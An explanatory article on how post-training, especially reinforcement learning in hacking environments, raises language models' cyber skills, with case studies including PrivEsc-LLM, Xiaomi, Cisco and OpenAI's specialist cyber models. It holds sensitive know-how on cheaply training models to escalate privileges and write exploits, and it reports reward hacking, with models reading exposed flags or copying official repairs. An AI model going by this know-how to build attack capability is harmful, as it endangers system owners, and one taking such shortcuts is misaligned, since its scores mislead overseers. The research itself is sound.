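# How post-training raises AI cyber capabilities, and why the gains can outpace developers' expectations

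## What does it mean to raise a capability after pretraining?

A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. During pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of a vast body of text and code. All later training is called post-training. It uses narrower material and turns the text predictor into an assistant, a programmer or, in computer security, a system that can find faults in software and use them to break in.

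These security skills are called cyber capabilities, and they help both defenders who want to fix flaws and attackers who want to exploit them. In April 2026, Anthropic released its language model Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model attributes this decision largely to the model's cyber capabilities.

Raising a capability means making a model succeed more often at some kind of task. This definition covers both adding a new ability and making an existing one more reliable.

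### From raw text to a released model

Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, a small model for security analysts, is a convenient example because *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was made. Meta first pretrained the Llama 3.1 models on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), according to the *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) from Alibaba's security laboratory. A model at the end of pretraining is called a base model. It continues text, so when given a question it may answer or add more questions. Cisco then continued pretraining the version with eight billion weights on 8 billion tokens of security material, about one two-thousandth of Meta's total, to produce its own base model, Foundation-Sec-8B.

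The next stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. Cisco used about two million examples generated by an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over a quarter were security questions, and about a third covered mathematics and coding. Every example laid out its reasoning before the answer because Cisco wanted its model to do the same.

In the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when an automatic check confirms success. Cisco's model produced five answers to each prompt, a program marked each one right or wrong, and training made answers like the successful ones more likely. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook about failed training runs, describes supervised fine-tuning as teaching form, and verifiable rewards as teaching judgement against a program such as a unit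 test. Many developers also use preference tuning, in which a trained model judges quality in place of the program. A program checks only what its author included. Cisco's first version checked only the final answer, and the model drifted into giving correct answers after empty or nonsensical reasoning, sometimes the single word "No", until the researchers added a penalty. Cisco then released the finished weights to the public.

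An environment consists of a task, the computer system in which the model acts and a check that scores the result. In much of Cisco's training, the environment was little more than a question and an answer key. Other environments contain a working machine with files, a command line and tests that run when the model has finished. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, a 2026 recipe for models that act through tools, draws its reinforcement learning tasks from 14 verifiable environments, including tool use, code generation and software engineering. A model cannot use a command line by itself, so developers wrap it in a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to the machine, returns the output, keeps a memory and gives the model another turn. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, uses "scaffolding"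 more broadly, to cover fine-tuning as well. The narrower sense is more useful here because it is limited to software that leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Developers save a model many times during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) follows an Amazon model through one stage of supervised fine-tuning and seven of reinforcement learning, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint. Anthropic calls its checkpoints "snapshots". Its staff had an early version of Mythos Preview for internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the system card appeared, but most of the card's test results come from the final snapshot. A claim about what "the model" can do therefore applies to one checkpoint, and an earlier or later one may do better or worse.

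### Same base, different weights

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change a model's weights, though accounts of post-training sometimes describe the underlying model as untouched. The mistake is understandable, because reinforcement learning appears to change surprisingly few weights. In an early measurement, *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that between 68.5 and 96 per cent of weights stayed the same.

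Later work has lowered that figure and partly explained it. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released models before and after each kind of training, counting a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical. Supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent of weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent. In one family built on an eight-billion-weight base, fine-tuning altered nearly every weight, and reinforcement learning then altered about 30 per cent of them, or some two and a half billion. Some weights seem unchanged only because of rounding. Developers commonly store weights with few digits of precision, so very small adjustments are lost. When Zhu and colleagues made the adjustments larger by raising the learning rate, most of the weights that had seemed unchanged did change. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found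 that the share of unchanged weights also shrinks as reinforcement learning goes on.

Two models have the same base model if their post-training began from the same pretrained weights, however much their weights have since diverged. The shared start has a detectable effect on which weights later training changes. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from one model but used different data and methods, and found that the weights they changed overlapped more than chance would produce. For one typical set of weights, the overlap was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 expected by chance.

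Models post-trained from the same base can still perform very differently. Chang and colleagues tested three models that different teams had built from GLM-4.5-Air-Base on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The release by the base's own developer scored 24.7 per cent, INTELLECT-3 scored 25.8 and Amazon's Rufus-Air scored 42.7. Amazon ran the comparison and built the highest-scoring model, which calls for some caution, but it tested all three models with the same software. Gains from one stage of post-training can also shrink in later stages. Rufus-Air scored 67.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, after the stage that trained it as a coding agent, but the finished model, two stages later, scored 65.6. Chang and colleagues warn that their ordering of stages cannot protect earlier gains, because every later stage updates the same weights.

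The boundary between pretraining and post-training is not always clear. Cisco's extra 8 billion tokens count as continued pretraining, so Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning has the same base as Cisco's other security models, which Cisco built from Llama 3.1 8B. But a table in the *XekRung Technical Report* lists the model as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1, with no continued pretraining. Alibaba's own XekRung-8B averages 81.0 per cent on 15 security benchmarks, against 72.0 for Qwen3-8B, the model from which Alibaba started. Alibaba gave it 5 billion tokens of continued pretraining before any fine-tuning, so the nine-point gain can't be credited to post-training alone.

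### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and carrying out an intrusion

Many of these security benchmarks consist of questions about threats and vulnerabilities, which a model can answer well without being able to attack anything. Three terms are useful for describing the practical skills. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that lets an outsider do something the designers did not intend. An exploit is working code, or a sequence of actions, that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about and so have had no chance to fix.

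*Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking skill, classifies finding a weakness in code and writing a working exploit for it as separate abilities. The exploit writer may have to defeat protections that don't hinder finding the weakness, such as the random placement of a program in memory. In April 2025 Irregular added a third ability, recognising that a particular machine runs software with a known flaw. An attacker with this ability and an old exploit can do a good deal of damage without discovering a new flaw.

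A complete intrusion takes more than exploiting a single flaw. The attacker must also scout the target, steal passwords or gain higher privileges in some other way, move from one machine to the next, and stay hidden throughout. Every step must succeed, so the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. Suppose an intrusion takes ten steps and a model completes each one 90% of the time, with no retries and no step affecting another. It will complete the whole intrusion about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power is 0.35). If it completes each step 99% of the time, that rises to about 90%. A model may therefore find and exploit single flaws well before it can run an attack alone, and a modest gain in reliability can then make the ability to run one seem to appear suddenly.

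Models have acquired these skills at different times. By early 2026, a model with eight billion weights, such as Cisco's, could answer 69 per cent of a standard set of threat-intelligence questions. That April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, as part of what it called a "striking leap" over its earlier models. The Frontier Model Forum's survey of its members' safety policies reflects the same division. Nearly every company treats zero-day discovery as a marker of serious risk, and most have a threshold for attacks that run from start to finish with little or no human help.

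Testers mostly use two formats to measure the practical skills. A capture-the-flag challenge is a self-contained puzzle in an isolated system. The solver might break a cipher or exploit a vulnerable program, and proves success by recovering a hidden piece of text, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where testers can watch a model attempt a longer attack. Ranges are closer to real conditions, though often no one is defending the network.

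### Where a gain comes from

Any of these scores can rise because of a new pretraining run, post-training on the same base model, or changes that don't alter the weights.

Mythos Preview is the natural example of pretraining raising cyber capabilities, but an imperfect one. Anthropic introduced it as a new large language model and said that it went through pretraining and then "substantial post-training", so either stage could have contributed to its lead over Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

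Two Cisco models offer a closer comparison for post-training. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct and Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning share a base model, Foundation-Sec-8B, but were post-trained differently. On 2,500 multiple-choice questions about cyber threats, the first scored 65.0 per cent and the second 69.1 per cent, level with a general Llama model almost nine times its size. The gain is small, and the questions test knowledge rather than hacking ability. Training also doesn't explain all of it, because the second model writes out its reasoning before it answers and so uses more computation on each question.

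That extra computation belongs with the changes that need no training, such as better tools, a better scaffold, more attempts and longer reasoning. In capture-the-flag tests, according to the Frontier Model Forum, developers give models direct access to hacking tools such as Bash, a command shell, or pwntools, a programming library for writing exploits. The Forum doesn't quantify the benefit, but it warns that differences in such help make developers' results hard to compare. OpenAI (2026) sells GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with more computation running in parallel on each request. OpenAI tests it separately where it judges that the setting could materially alter the risk.

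Version numbers are a poor guide to how a model was changed. GPT-5.5 has a new base model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. Olmo 3.1 Think was made without a new base. In an update to its *Olmo 3* announcement, the research institute Ai2 explains that it resumed the earlier model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors, which added more than 20 points on one test of following instructions. Two names can also refer to a single model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents them as one model with different safeguards, and Fable's block certain cybersecurity tasks. The version number also stays the same when a user builds a better scaffold around an existing model.

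Outsiders can't tell from a new model's name why it breaks into more systems than the last one did. This matters for two claims about cyber capabilities. The first is that post-training can raise them sharply without a new base model. Testing this requires models that share a base and face the same tasks, with the same tools and the same number of attempts. The second is that such gains have surprised developers. A big improvement over the previous model is weak evidence for this, because the developer may have expected it. Anthropic saw early signs during training that Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities, and was concerned enough to hold a 24-hour internal review before letting its staff use the model widely. Showing that a developer was surprised requires knowing how much cyber skill it expected before the results came in.

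## How does reinforcement learning in cyber environments raise a skill?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets a model learn from its own attempts in an environment, without worked examples to imitate. It quickly improves skills that the model already shows occasionally, but does little for skills that the model never shows.

### One training step

Privilege escalation is the stage of an intrusion at which an attacker with an ordinary user's account gains an administrator's powers. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, PrivEsc-LLM, to do this on practice Linux machines. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together raised its success rate on a separate test from 41 to 93 per cent.

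The model made eight attempts at each practice machine. In each attempt, it issued commands and read the results for up to 20 rounds. The attempts differed because a language model picks each token at random, with some tokens more probable than others. After each attempt, a program checked whether the model had obtained a random secret from a file that only an administrator could open.

The next task is to compare each attempt with the other seven. Most developers do this with some version of Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *MDP-GRPO* (2026) credits to Shao and colleagues (2024). GRPO gives each attempt a number called its advantage:

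A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and one of eight attempts succeeds. The group mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.65, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about −0.38. The eight advantages add up to zero. If seven attempts had succeeded, each success would have an advantage of about +0.38 and the failure about −2.65. A result therefore counts for more when it is unusual for that task. These figures use the population standard deviation, as *Dr. MAS* (2026) does. The sample standard deviation would give advantages slightly closer to zero.

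The training software then adjusts the weights. For each attempt, it calculates the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that attempt more likely. It multiplies each direction by the attempt's advantage and adds the results together:

change in weights ∝ Σ Aᵢ ∇ log P(attempt i)

Here P is the probability of the model producing the attempt, and ∇ log P is the direction of change in the weights that raises P. The update makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The calculation of P includes only the text the model wrote, not the machine's output.

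Every command in an attempt receives the same advantage, including useless ones that came before a success. A single group of attempts isn't enough to distinguish the decisive command from the useless ones. Over many groups, though, helpful commands appear more often in successes than in failures, so much of the error cancels out.

Developers usually limit how far a training step can move the model. The objective in *MDP-GRPO* caps the effect of any one attempt and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Yang and colleagues used a similar penalty at Cisco, with the fine-tuned checkpoint as the reference. Normann and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation. In the example, with rewards of 1 and 0, this would give an advantage of +0.875 for the success and −0.125 for each failure, so the success would still have seven times the weight of each failure. The division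 matters when a step combines several tasks, because it gives relatively more weight to tasks the model almost always fails or almost always solves.

Large developers do the same thing with many more tasks at once. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the latest models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, each step covered 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts per task, or about 25,000 attempts averaging between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens. Coding made up 68 per cent of the tasks and cyber security only 4 per cent.

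### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts at a task fail, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls this the "dead zone". The model also learns nothing when all eight attempts succeed, but then there is little left to learn.

If a model succeeds on a single attempt with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success, which avoids the dead zone, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers call this pass@k.

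| Success rate on one attempt | At least one success in 8 attempts | At least one success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 15% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% |

This is the exploration barrier. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, only about one in every 125 groups of eight attempts will contain a success. If its attempts were as long as Xiaomi's, it would generate more than 100 million tokens for each success. The barrier shrinks gradually as the success rate rises. *I-SDPO* (2026) points out that even at a success rate of 10 per cent, nearly one in five groups of 16 attempts contains only failures.

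A rare success is also poor evidence of what worked. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that the update becomes noisy when it depends on one or two successful attempts, because there are too few to average out lucky or irrelevant steps. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and a model's relative performance. Weaker models would fail more often anyway, so this doesn't prove that the failures caused the lower performance.

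Many developers discard groups in which every attempt has the same result and fill the step with other tasks. Xiaomi does this for all its training. Discarding these groups keeps useless ones out of the step, but the model still learns nothing from tasks it can't yet do.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that occasionally succeeds, so Normann and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to get their model to that point. In Xiaomi's smallest experiment, supervised fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen3.5-9B, an existing model with nine billion weights, from 5.7 to 31.3 per cent on an in-house test of reproducing known vulnerabilities. Xiaomi's own larger models generated the training material, which included 11 billion tokens on cyber security. Reinforcement learning on about a thousand practice tasks then raised the score to 47.0 per cent.

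If every task were equally hard, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would have been about 37 per cent before fine-tuning and 95 per cent after. The real figures would be lower, because some tasks are much harder than average and all eight attempts at them can fail. Xiaomi tested the model on the same kind of tasks it was trained on, so the gains may not carry over fully to other cyber work.

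The choice of training examples also matters. Normann and colleagues made examples for a small model by having a larger one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, solve practice machines, sometimes with the solution in view and sometimes without it. The small model solved 73 per cent of unseen practice machines after training on the examples made without the solution, compared with 65 per cent after training on those made with it. A model that can see the solution may take steps that the small model could not work out, and its examples may show less of how to recover from a dead end.

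Easier starting tasks can also help when a model almost never completes the full task. Suppose a task has three stages, and the model completes each of them 10 per cent of the time. It completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts, so a group of eight attempts will almost always contain only failures. But if a developer turns each stage into a separate task, a group of eight attempts at one stage has a 57 per cent chance of containing at least one success. Once training has raised the success rate on each stage to 90 per cent, the model completes the whole task about 73 per cent of the time and can start training on it.

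David Brumley, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has designed cyber environments along these lines, according to ZenML's *Reinforcement Learning Environments for Autonomous Cybersecurity Testing* (2026), a summary of one of his talks. His tasks range from toy programs through capture-the-flag challenges to heavily protected software, and from triggering a flaw to taking full control of a program. *Max Out GRPO Signal* makes the difficulty continuously adjustable by giving the model the start of a known solution to complete, then lengthening or shortening it to keep the success rate near a target. *XRPO* (2025) adds solved examples to the prompt for problems on which every attempt has failed. The last two methods come from work on general reasoning problems, so it is uncertain how well they would work on long hacking tasks.

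### A toy learning curve

A very simple model shows why progress can be slow at first and then fast. Imagine a system with one adjustable parameter, θ, and one task. The parameter sets the success rate p through the usual S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The slope of this curve is dp/dθ = p(1 − p). With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is simply p. Plain gradient ascent moves θ at a speed equal to the slope of the average reward, so dθ/dt = p(1 − p). By the chain rule, the success rate then changes at

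dp/dt = (dp/dθ)(dθ/dt) = [p(1 − p)]²

One factor of p(1 − p) reflects how quickly θ moves. It is small when p is near 0, because successes are rare, and when p is near 1, because each success teaches little. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) finds that the update from any one choice is proportional to one minus its probability, so a rare success has a large effect when it happens. The other factor is the slope of the S-shaped curve, which is almost flat at both ends. *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems* (Walton, 2020) analyses a version with any number of choices. With two choices, one always rewarded and the other never, its equation reduces to this one apart from a constant.

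Integrating 1/[p(1 − p)]² gives the time needed to move between two success rates. It is the difference between the values of this function at the two rates:

F(p) = 2 ln[p / (1 − p)] + 1/(1 − p) − 1/p

F is about −108.2 at 1 per cent, −13.3 at 10 per cent and +13.3 at 90 per cent. Going from 1 to 10 per cent therefore takes about 95 units of time, and going from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 27. The unit is arbitrary, so only the proportions matter. Halfway through the time it takes to go from 1 to 90 per cent, the success rate is only about 2.4 per cent. Starting at 0.1 per cent would add about 900 units, which is another form of the exploration barrier.

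Real training departs from this curve in several ways. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, speeds up the slow early part. With very large groups, the rate becomes [p(1 − p)] to the power 1.5, and the climb from 1 to 10 per cent takes only about 1.3 times as long as the climb from 10 to 90 per cent, instead of 3.6 times. Small groups bring back much of the delay, because at a success rate of 1 per cent, more than nine in ten groups of eight attempts contain no success.

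A real model also shares its weights across tasks, so practice on one can raise the success rate on another before the model has ever solved it. Xiaomi saw a similar effect when it trained a model on coding with four scaffolds, and average success with three others rose from about 50 to 66 per cent. A benchmark score combines many tasks with different starting success rates, so it can rise gradually even when success on individual tasks rises suddenly. During Xiaomi's main run, its largest model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, rose fairly steadily from 58.4 to 72.6.

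Unlike the toy success rate, a real one can fall. In all four versions of Normann and colleagues' training, success on unseen practice machines peaked and then declined, while success on the training machines stayed high. The toy curve is best used to explain why a low score early in training is a poor guide to later scores. It can't predict when a particular skill will start improving quickly.

### Why cyber tasks suit the method

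Reinforcement learning requires scoring an enormous number of attempts, so each check must take little compute. A short program can check the outcome of many cyber tasks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the program compares the text the model submits with the correct answer. In Xiaomi's cyber environments, the model must produce an input that triggers a known flaw, and the program compares the type and location of the resulting crash with those in the original report of the flaw. By contrast, Xiaomi needs language models to judge the results of many of its office and design tasks.

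Even question-answering tasks can be checked automatically. *Minerva* (2026) trains models to analyse reports of cyber attacks and scores their answers against standard catalogues of attack techniques. An answer that names the right technique but the wrong variety of it can earn partial credit, so the model can still learn when none of its answers to a question is fully correct.

Practice material is also plentiful. Xiaomi takes the flaws its models practise on from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously tests open-source software for crashes, and counts tens of thousands of confirmed cases there. Developers can generate environments automatically too. Normann and colleagues wrote ten generators, each of which plants one kind of weakness in a fresh machine. The generators vary the names, passwords and file locations so the model can't succeed by memorising them. The researchers also kept the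 values used in the final test out of the training machines.

Cyber tasks can use the same kind of environment as coding tasks, so a developer that already trains coding agents can add cyber tasks without building a separate system. Xiaomi ran both kinds of task in the same training run, using variants of one simple scaffold. It has also released about 3,000 software engineering tasks and 1,000 vulnerability tasks, along with the software for training on them.

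### Long tasks and sparse rewards

A cyber attempt may involve many commands but receive only one score at the end, for success or failure. Such sparse rewards reveal little about which commands helped. Normann and colleagues considered rewarding partial progress but had no reliable way to detect it automatically across different kinds of security weakness. They instead used fine-tuning to teach the individual steps and reinforcement learning to reward the final result.

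Long attempts also make a large training system harder to run. Xiaomi found that the average duration of an attempt varied by a factor of 66 across 25 sources of training tasks. Short attempts finish first, so a batch gathered too early contains too many of them. When Xiaomi has enough results for a training step, it pauses the unfinished attempts and resumes them after the step has changed the model's weights. A long attempt may therefore combine work from several versions of the model, and the software has to correct for the differences between them.

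### Checks that reward the wrong thing

A faulty check makes a test score misleading. In training, it also teaches the model to repeat whatever earned the undeserved reward, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

Recovering a flag doesn't prove that a model exploited the target, because it might instead find the flag exposed in a file, remember a published solution or look one up. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 capture-the-flag challenges. The record of the model's actions showed a working exploit behind only 62 to 87 per cent of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark.

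Some of the remainder was legitimate. Human reviewers looked at 127 flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning and concluded that the model had worked out 115 of them and recalled nine from its training. Language models did most of the other classification, though security researchers who rechecked a sample usually agreed with them. Milner and colleagues studied tests, but the problem carries over to training. They note that an earlier project, CTF-Dojo, trained models on 486 attempts chosen because they had produced the right flag, without checking how they got it. Reinforcement learning that also checked only the flag would reward reading an exposed flag as much as exploiting the program.

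Large programs contain many flaws, so a model rewarded for any crash could keep returning to the easiest one. A common solution is to run the model's input on the program from before and after its developers repaired the intended flaw, and accept it only if it crashes just the older version. Xiaomi found this unreliable because the check rejects correct answers if the repair was incomplete, and unrelated changes between the versions can also alter the result. Xiaomi therefore compares crashes with the original report and tells the model exactly what type of crash to produce and in which function.

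According to ZenML, Brumley argues that such precise directions make the task too narrow, because a model told where to look can study one function and never learn to search a whole program. In his alternative, the model tries to find every flaw, and a program tests each one it submits. The score combines the share of known flaws the model found with the share of its submissions that are real flaws. If the model finds a flaw the designers missed, they add it to the answer key.

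Xiaomi's design gives a cleaner reward for reproducing a flaw that someone has already located, while Brumley's comes closer to training the discovery of new flaws. Brumley has a commercial interest in the question. His team supplies the environments to AI developers, and he is also chief AI and science officer at Bugcrowd, which collaborates on them. But he has a strong example of how hard it is to build a program with exactly one flaw. The Cyber Grand Challenge, a $60 million competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency, used programs that experts had prepared by hand, and half of those programs contained flaws that the organisers did not know about.

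Models can also take shortcuts that the environment leaves open. In Xiaomi's software repair tasks, they sometimes downloaded a newer version of the program and copied the official repair. Xiaomi cut off network access, removed leftover traces of the solutions and had another AI agent search for more shortcuts, repeating the cleaning until the agent found none. During the final run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2 per cent of attempts, though the auditors may have missed some.

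A reward that is accurate but badly chosen can do harm too. Normann and colleagues added a bonus for gaining administrator powers in fewer rounds. Models trained with it often tried familiar exploits before looking for evidence that they would work. By the end of training, these models solved 75 per cent of unseen practice machines, compared with 83 per cent for models rewarded only for success. Each figure comes from only 100 runs, so the gap could partly reflect chance, but the bonus produced the same eight-point drop when the researchers added it to another version of the reward.

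### What a good environment takes to build

A reinforcement learning environment needs an accurate, consistent way to check whether each attempt succeeded, and the check must cost little to run. The machine the model works on must be isolated and easy to reset. The tasks must be hard enough to teach the model something but easy enough for some attempts to succeed, so they need to get harder as the model improves.

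A training environment should also resemble the work the developer cares about. Xiaomi gives its models both the source code and a working copy of the program, because security researchers can normally run the programs they study. Much of the expertise needed to build realistic environments is hard to find in print. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026), which grew out of a workshop with participants from academia, industry and government, tries to collect the practical knowledge that published work on training network defenders leaves out.

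Once the environments are built, training on them can be cheap. Normann and colleagues put the computing cost of their final model at about $121, and its reinforcement learning took 11.5 hours on four high-end processors. The estimate excludes the alternatives they trained and rejected, and the work of designing the generators. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning across all subjects for its largest model.

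Preparing the environments is slower work, partly because removing one shortcut can expose another. Environments that use real software also need the right version and components, and a check that fits the flaw. Some developers now buy environments ready-made. ZenML reports that Brumley's team delivers up to 10,000 new cyber environments a month to companies that build frontier models.

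## How much has post-training raised cyber skill when the base model stayed the same?

The largest well-measured gain is in a small model, where further training raised the success rate at taking over practice Linux machines from 41 to 93 per cent without changing the model's original weights. Measured gains are smaller for frontier models, the most capable available at a given time. OpenAI's specialist cyber models score roughly 4 to 14 percentage points higher than the general models they are built on, and part of that lead may come from refusing fewer requests.

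### PrivEsc-LLM

Normann and colleagues made PrivEsc-LLM from Qwen3 4B, a model with four billion weights. Its developer had already trained it to follow instructions, so it was not a base model, and the experiment measures what further post-training added. The researchers froze the original weights, so the models before and after training share the same base. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the output of the original ones. For a table of 2,000 by 2,000 weights, or four million numbers, an adapter like theirs would add 32,000 numbers, which is less than 1 per cent.

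The final test used 12 Linux machines, each with a different weakness, such as a password left in a command history or a scheduled task that an ordinary user could hijack. Ten weaknesses were of types the model had practised on, though with different programs, passwords and file locations. Another let the user run any command as administrator. The last involved Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers. The researchers kept that type out of training. Each model had ten runs on each machine, with up to 60 rounds of commands per run. The main measure was success within the first 20 rounds.

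| Model | Success within 20 rounds | Computing cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before training | 40.8% | $0.0041 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 79.2% | $0.0027 |
| After reinforcement learning (PrivEsc-LLM) | 93.3% | $0.0021 |
| Gemma 4 31B, a larger open model | 80.8% | about $0.012 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, which produced the training examples | 99.2% | $0.0047 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | $0.176 |

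These gains are too large to be luck. With 120 runs per model, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 33 to 50 per cent before training, 71 to 86 per cent after fine-tuning and 87 to 97 per cent after reinforcement learning. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they are calculated as if every run were independent, but the ten runs on each machine tend to succeed or fail together.

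Fine-tuning produced 46 of the 63 extra successes, and reinforcement learning produced the other 17. Eleven of those 17 came from two machines. The fine-tuned model had tried too few passwords on one and had often failed to finish a multi-step attack within 20 rounds on the other. Some of the fine-tuning gain may also have little to do with security, because the examples taught the model to issue valid commands through the scaffold's two tools.

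Qwen3 14B, a model from the same family with more than three times as many weights, succeeded in only 51.7 per cent of runs, so size alone didn't close the gap. But results depended heavily on the number of rounds allowed. DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model, succeeded in 52.5 per cent of runs within 20 rounds and 92.5 per cent within 60. Within five rounds, PrivEsc-LLM beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 78.3 to 66.7 per cent. A tight limit favours a model that has already learned where to look, and PrivEsc-LLM's training had also rewarded quick successes slightly more than slow ones.

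The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. In a later check with 240 new runs for each model and prompt, the untrained Qwen3 4B scored 42.1 per cent with detailed instructions but only 21.7 per cent with minimal ones. PrivEsc-LLM scored between 88.3 and 91.7 per cent whichever prompt it had. Training therefore added 46 to 50 percentage points with the detailed prompt and 67 to 70 with the minimal one. A developer who tests the starting model with a poor prompt will credit post-training with improvements that better instructions could have produced. The new runs also suggest that chance slightly raised the original score of 93.3 per cent.

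All eight of PrivEsc-LLM's failures came on the Docker machine, where it succeeded in two runs out of ten. In every failed run the model found that it had access to Docker, and it usually gained administrator powers inside a new container, but it failed to use them to take control of the machine itself. Forty more rounds added only one success. Gemma 4 31B solved the same machine in all ten runs without this training, so Normann and colleagues suspect that PrivEsc-LLM's starting model had too little knowledge of Docker. Only one family of weaknesses was withheld from training, so these results are limited evidence of how the training transfers to new kinds of weakness.

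Training lowered the cost per success because far fewer runs failed, even though the average run cost slightly more (about 0.20 cents, up from 0.17). The savings over Claude Opus 4.7 cover the model's $121 training cost after about 700 successes. Against DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is much cheaper than Claude, that takes about 47,000 successes. The main practical advantage over DeepSeek is that PrivEsc-LLM fits on one consumer graphics card, so a company can run it without sending data about its machines to anyone else.

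In an earlier study, a human penetration tester with seven years' experience solved about 75 per cent of the same scenarios, with roughly five minutes for each. The tester had internet access and a free choice of tools, so the comparison with the models is loose. Every machine in the test was vulnerable, so the results can't show how often PrivEsc-LLM would report a flaw that isn't there, or whether it would stop when a machine is secure.

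### Security knowledge and the edge of post-training

Cisco's two security models, which share a base but had different post-training, differ much less. On 2,500 questions about cyber threats, the reasoning model scored 4.1 points higher, which is about 100 more correct answers. It did better on a test of matching known vulnerabilities to the type of programming weakness behind them, scoring 75.3 per cent, the highest of the 19 models that Yang and colleagues compared.

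This comparison is between two post-trained models, so it doesn't measure how much post-training added to the base model in either case. After fine-tuning, the older model had preference tuning, while the newer one, a reasoning model, had reinforcement learning. Only about 40 per cent of the reinforcement learning material concerned security, so the newer model's lead may come as much from better general reasoning as from security training. Yang and colleagues also used different sampling settings for the two models, allowing the newer one more randomness. None of the ten security benchmarks required either model to break into anything.

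Alibaba's XekRung-8B is a borderline case because its nine-point gain followed both continued pretraining and post-training. Without a score from the checkpoint between the two stages, we cannot tell how much each contributed.

Xiaomi's fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-9B used more than twice as much security material as Alibaba's continued pretraining, but it still counts as post-training because the model was imitating worked examples. "The same base" therefore means no new pretraining run, but it allows a great deal of new material. Xiaomi's fine-tuning raised the model's score at reproducing known flaws in real programs from 5.7 to 47.0 per cent. Among the small-model results, this is the closest evidence to real hacking.

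### OpenAI's specialist models

OpenAI has released a series of cyber models for approved defenders, each with a general counterpart. It previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber in May 2026, and Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* describes the model as built on top of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 25.95 per cent on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities in real software, the scores were much closer, at 85.6 and 81.8 per cent.

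Specialist training improved exploit writing more than it improved performance on CyberGym. GPT-5.5, the general model, already solved more than four-fifths of CyberGym, so it had little room to improve there, but it failed three times out of four at writing exploits.

In August 2026, OpenAI followed with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it announced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for giving vetted defenders access to riskier capabilities. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, OpenAI built the model on GPT-5.6 Sol and trained it for work such as finding zero-days and combining several exploits into one attack.

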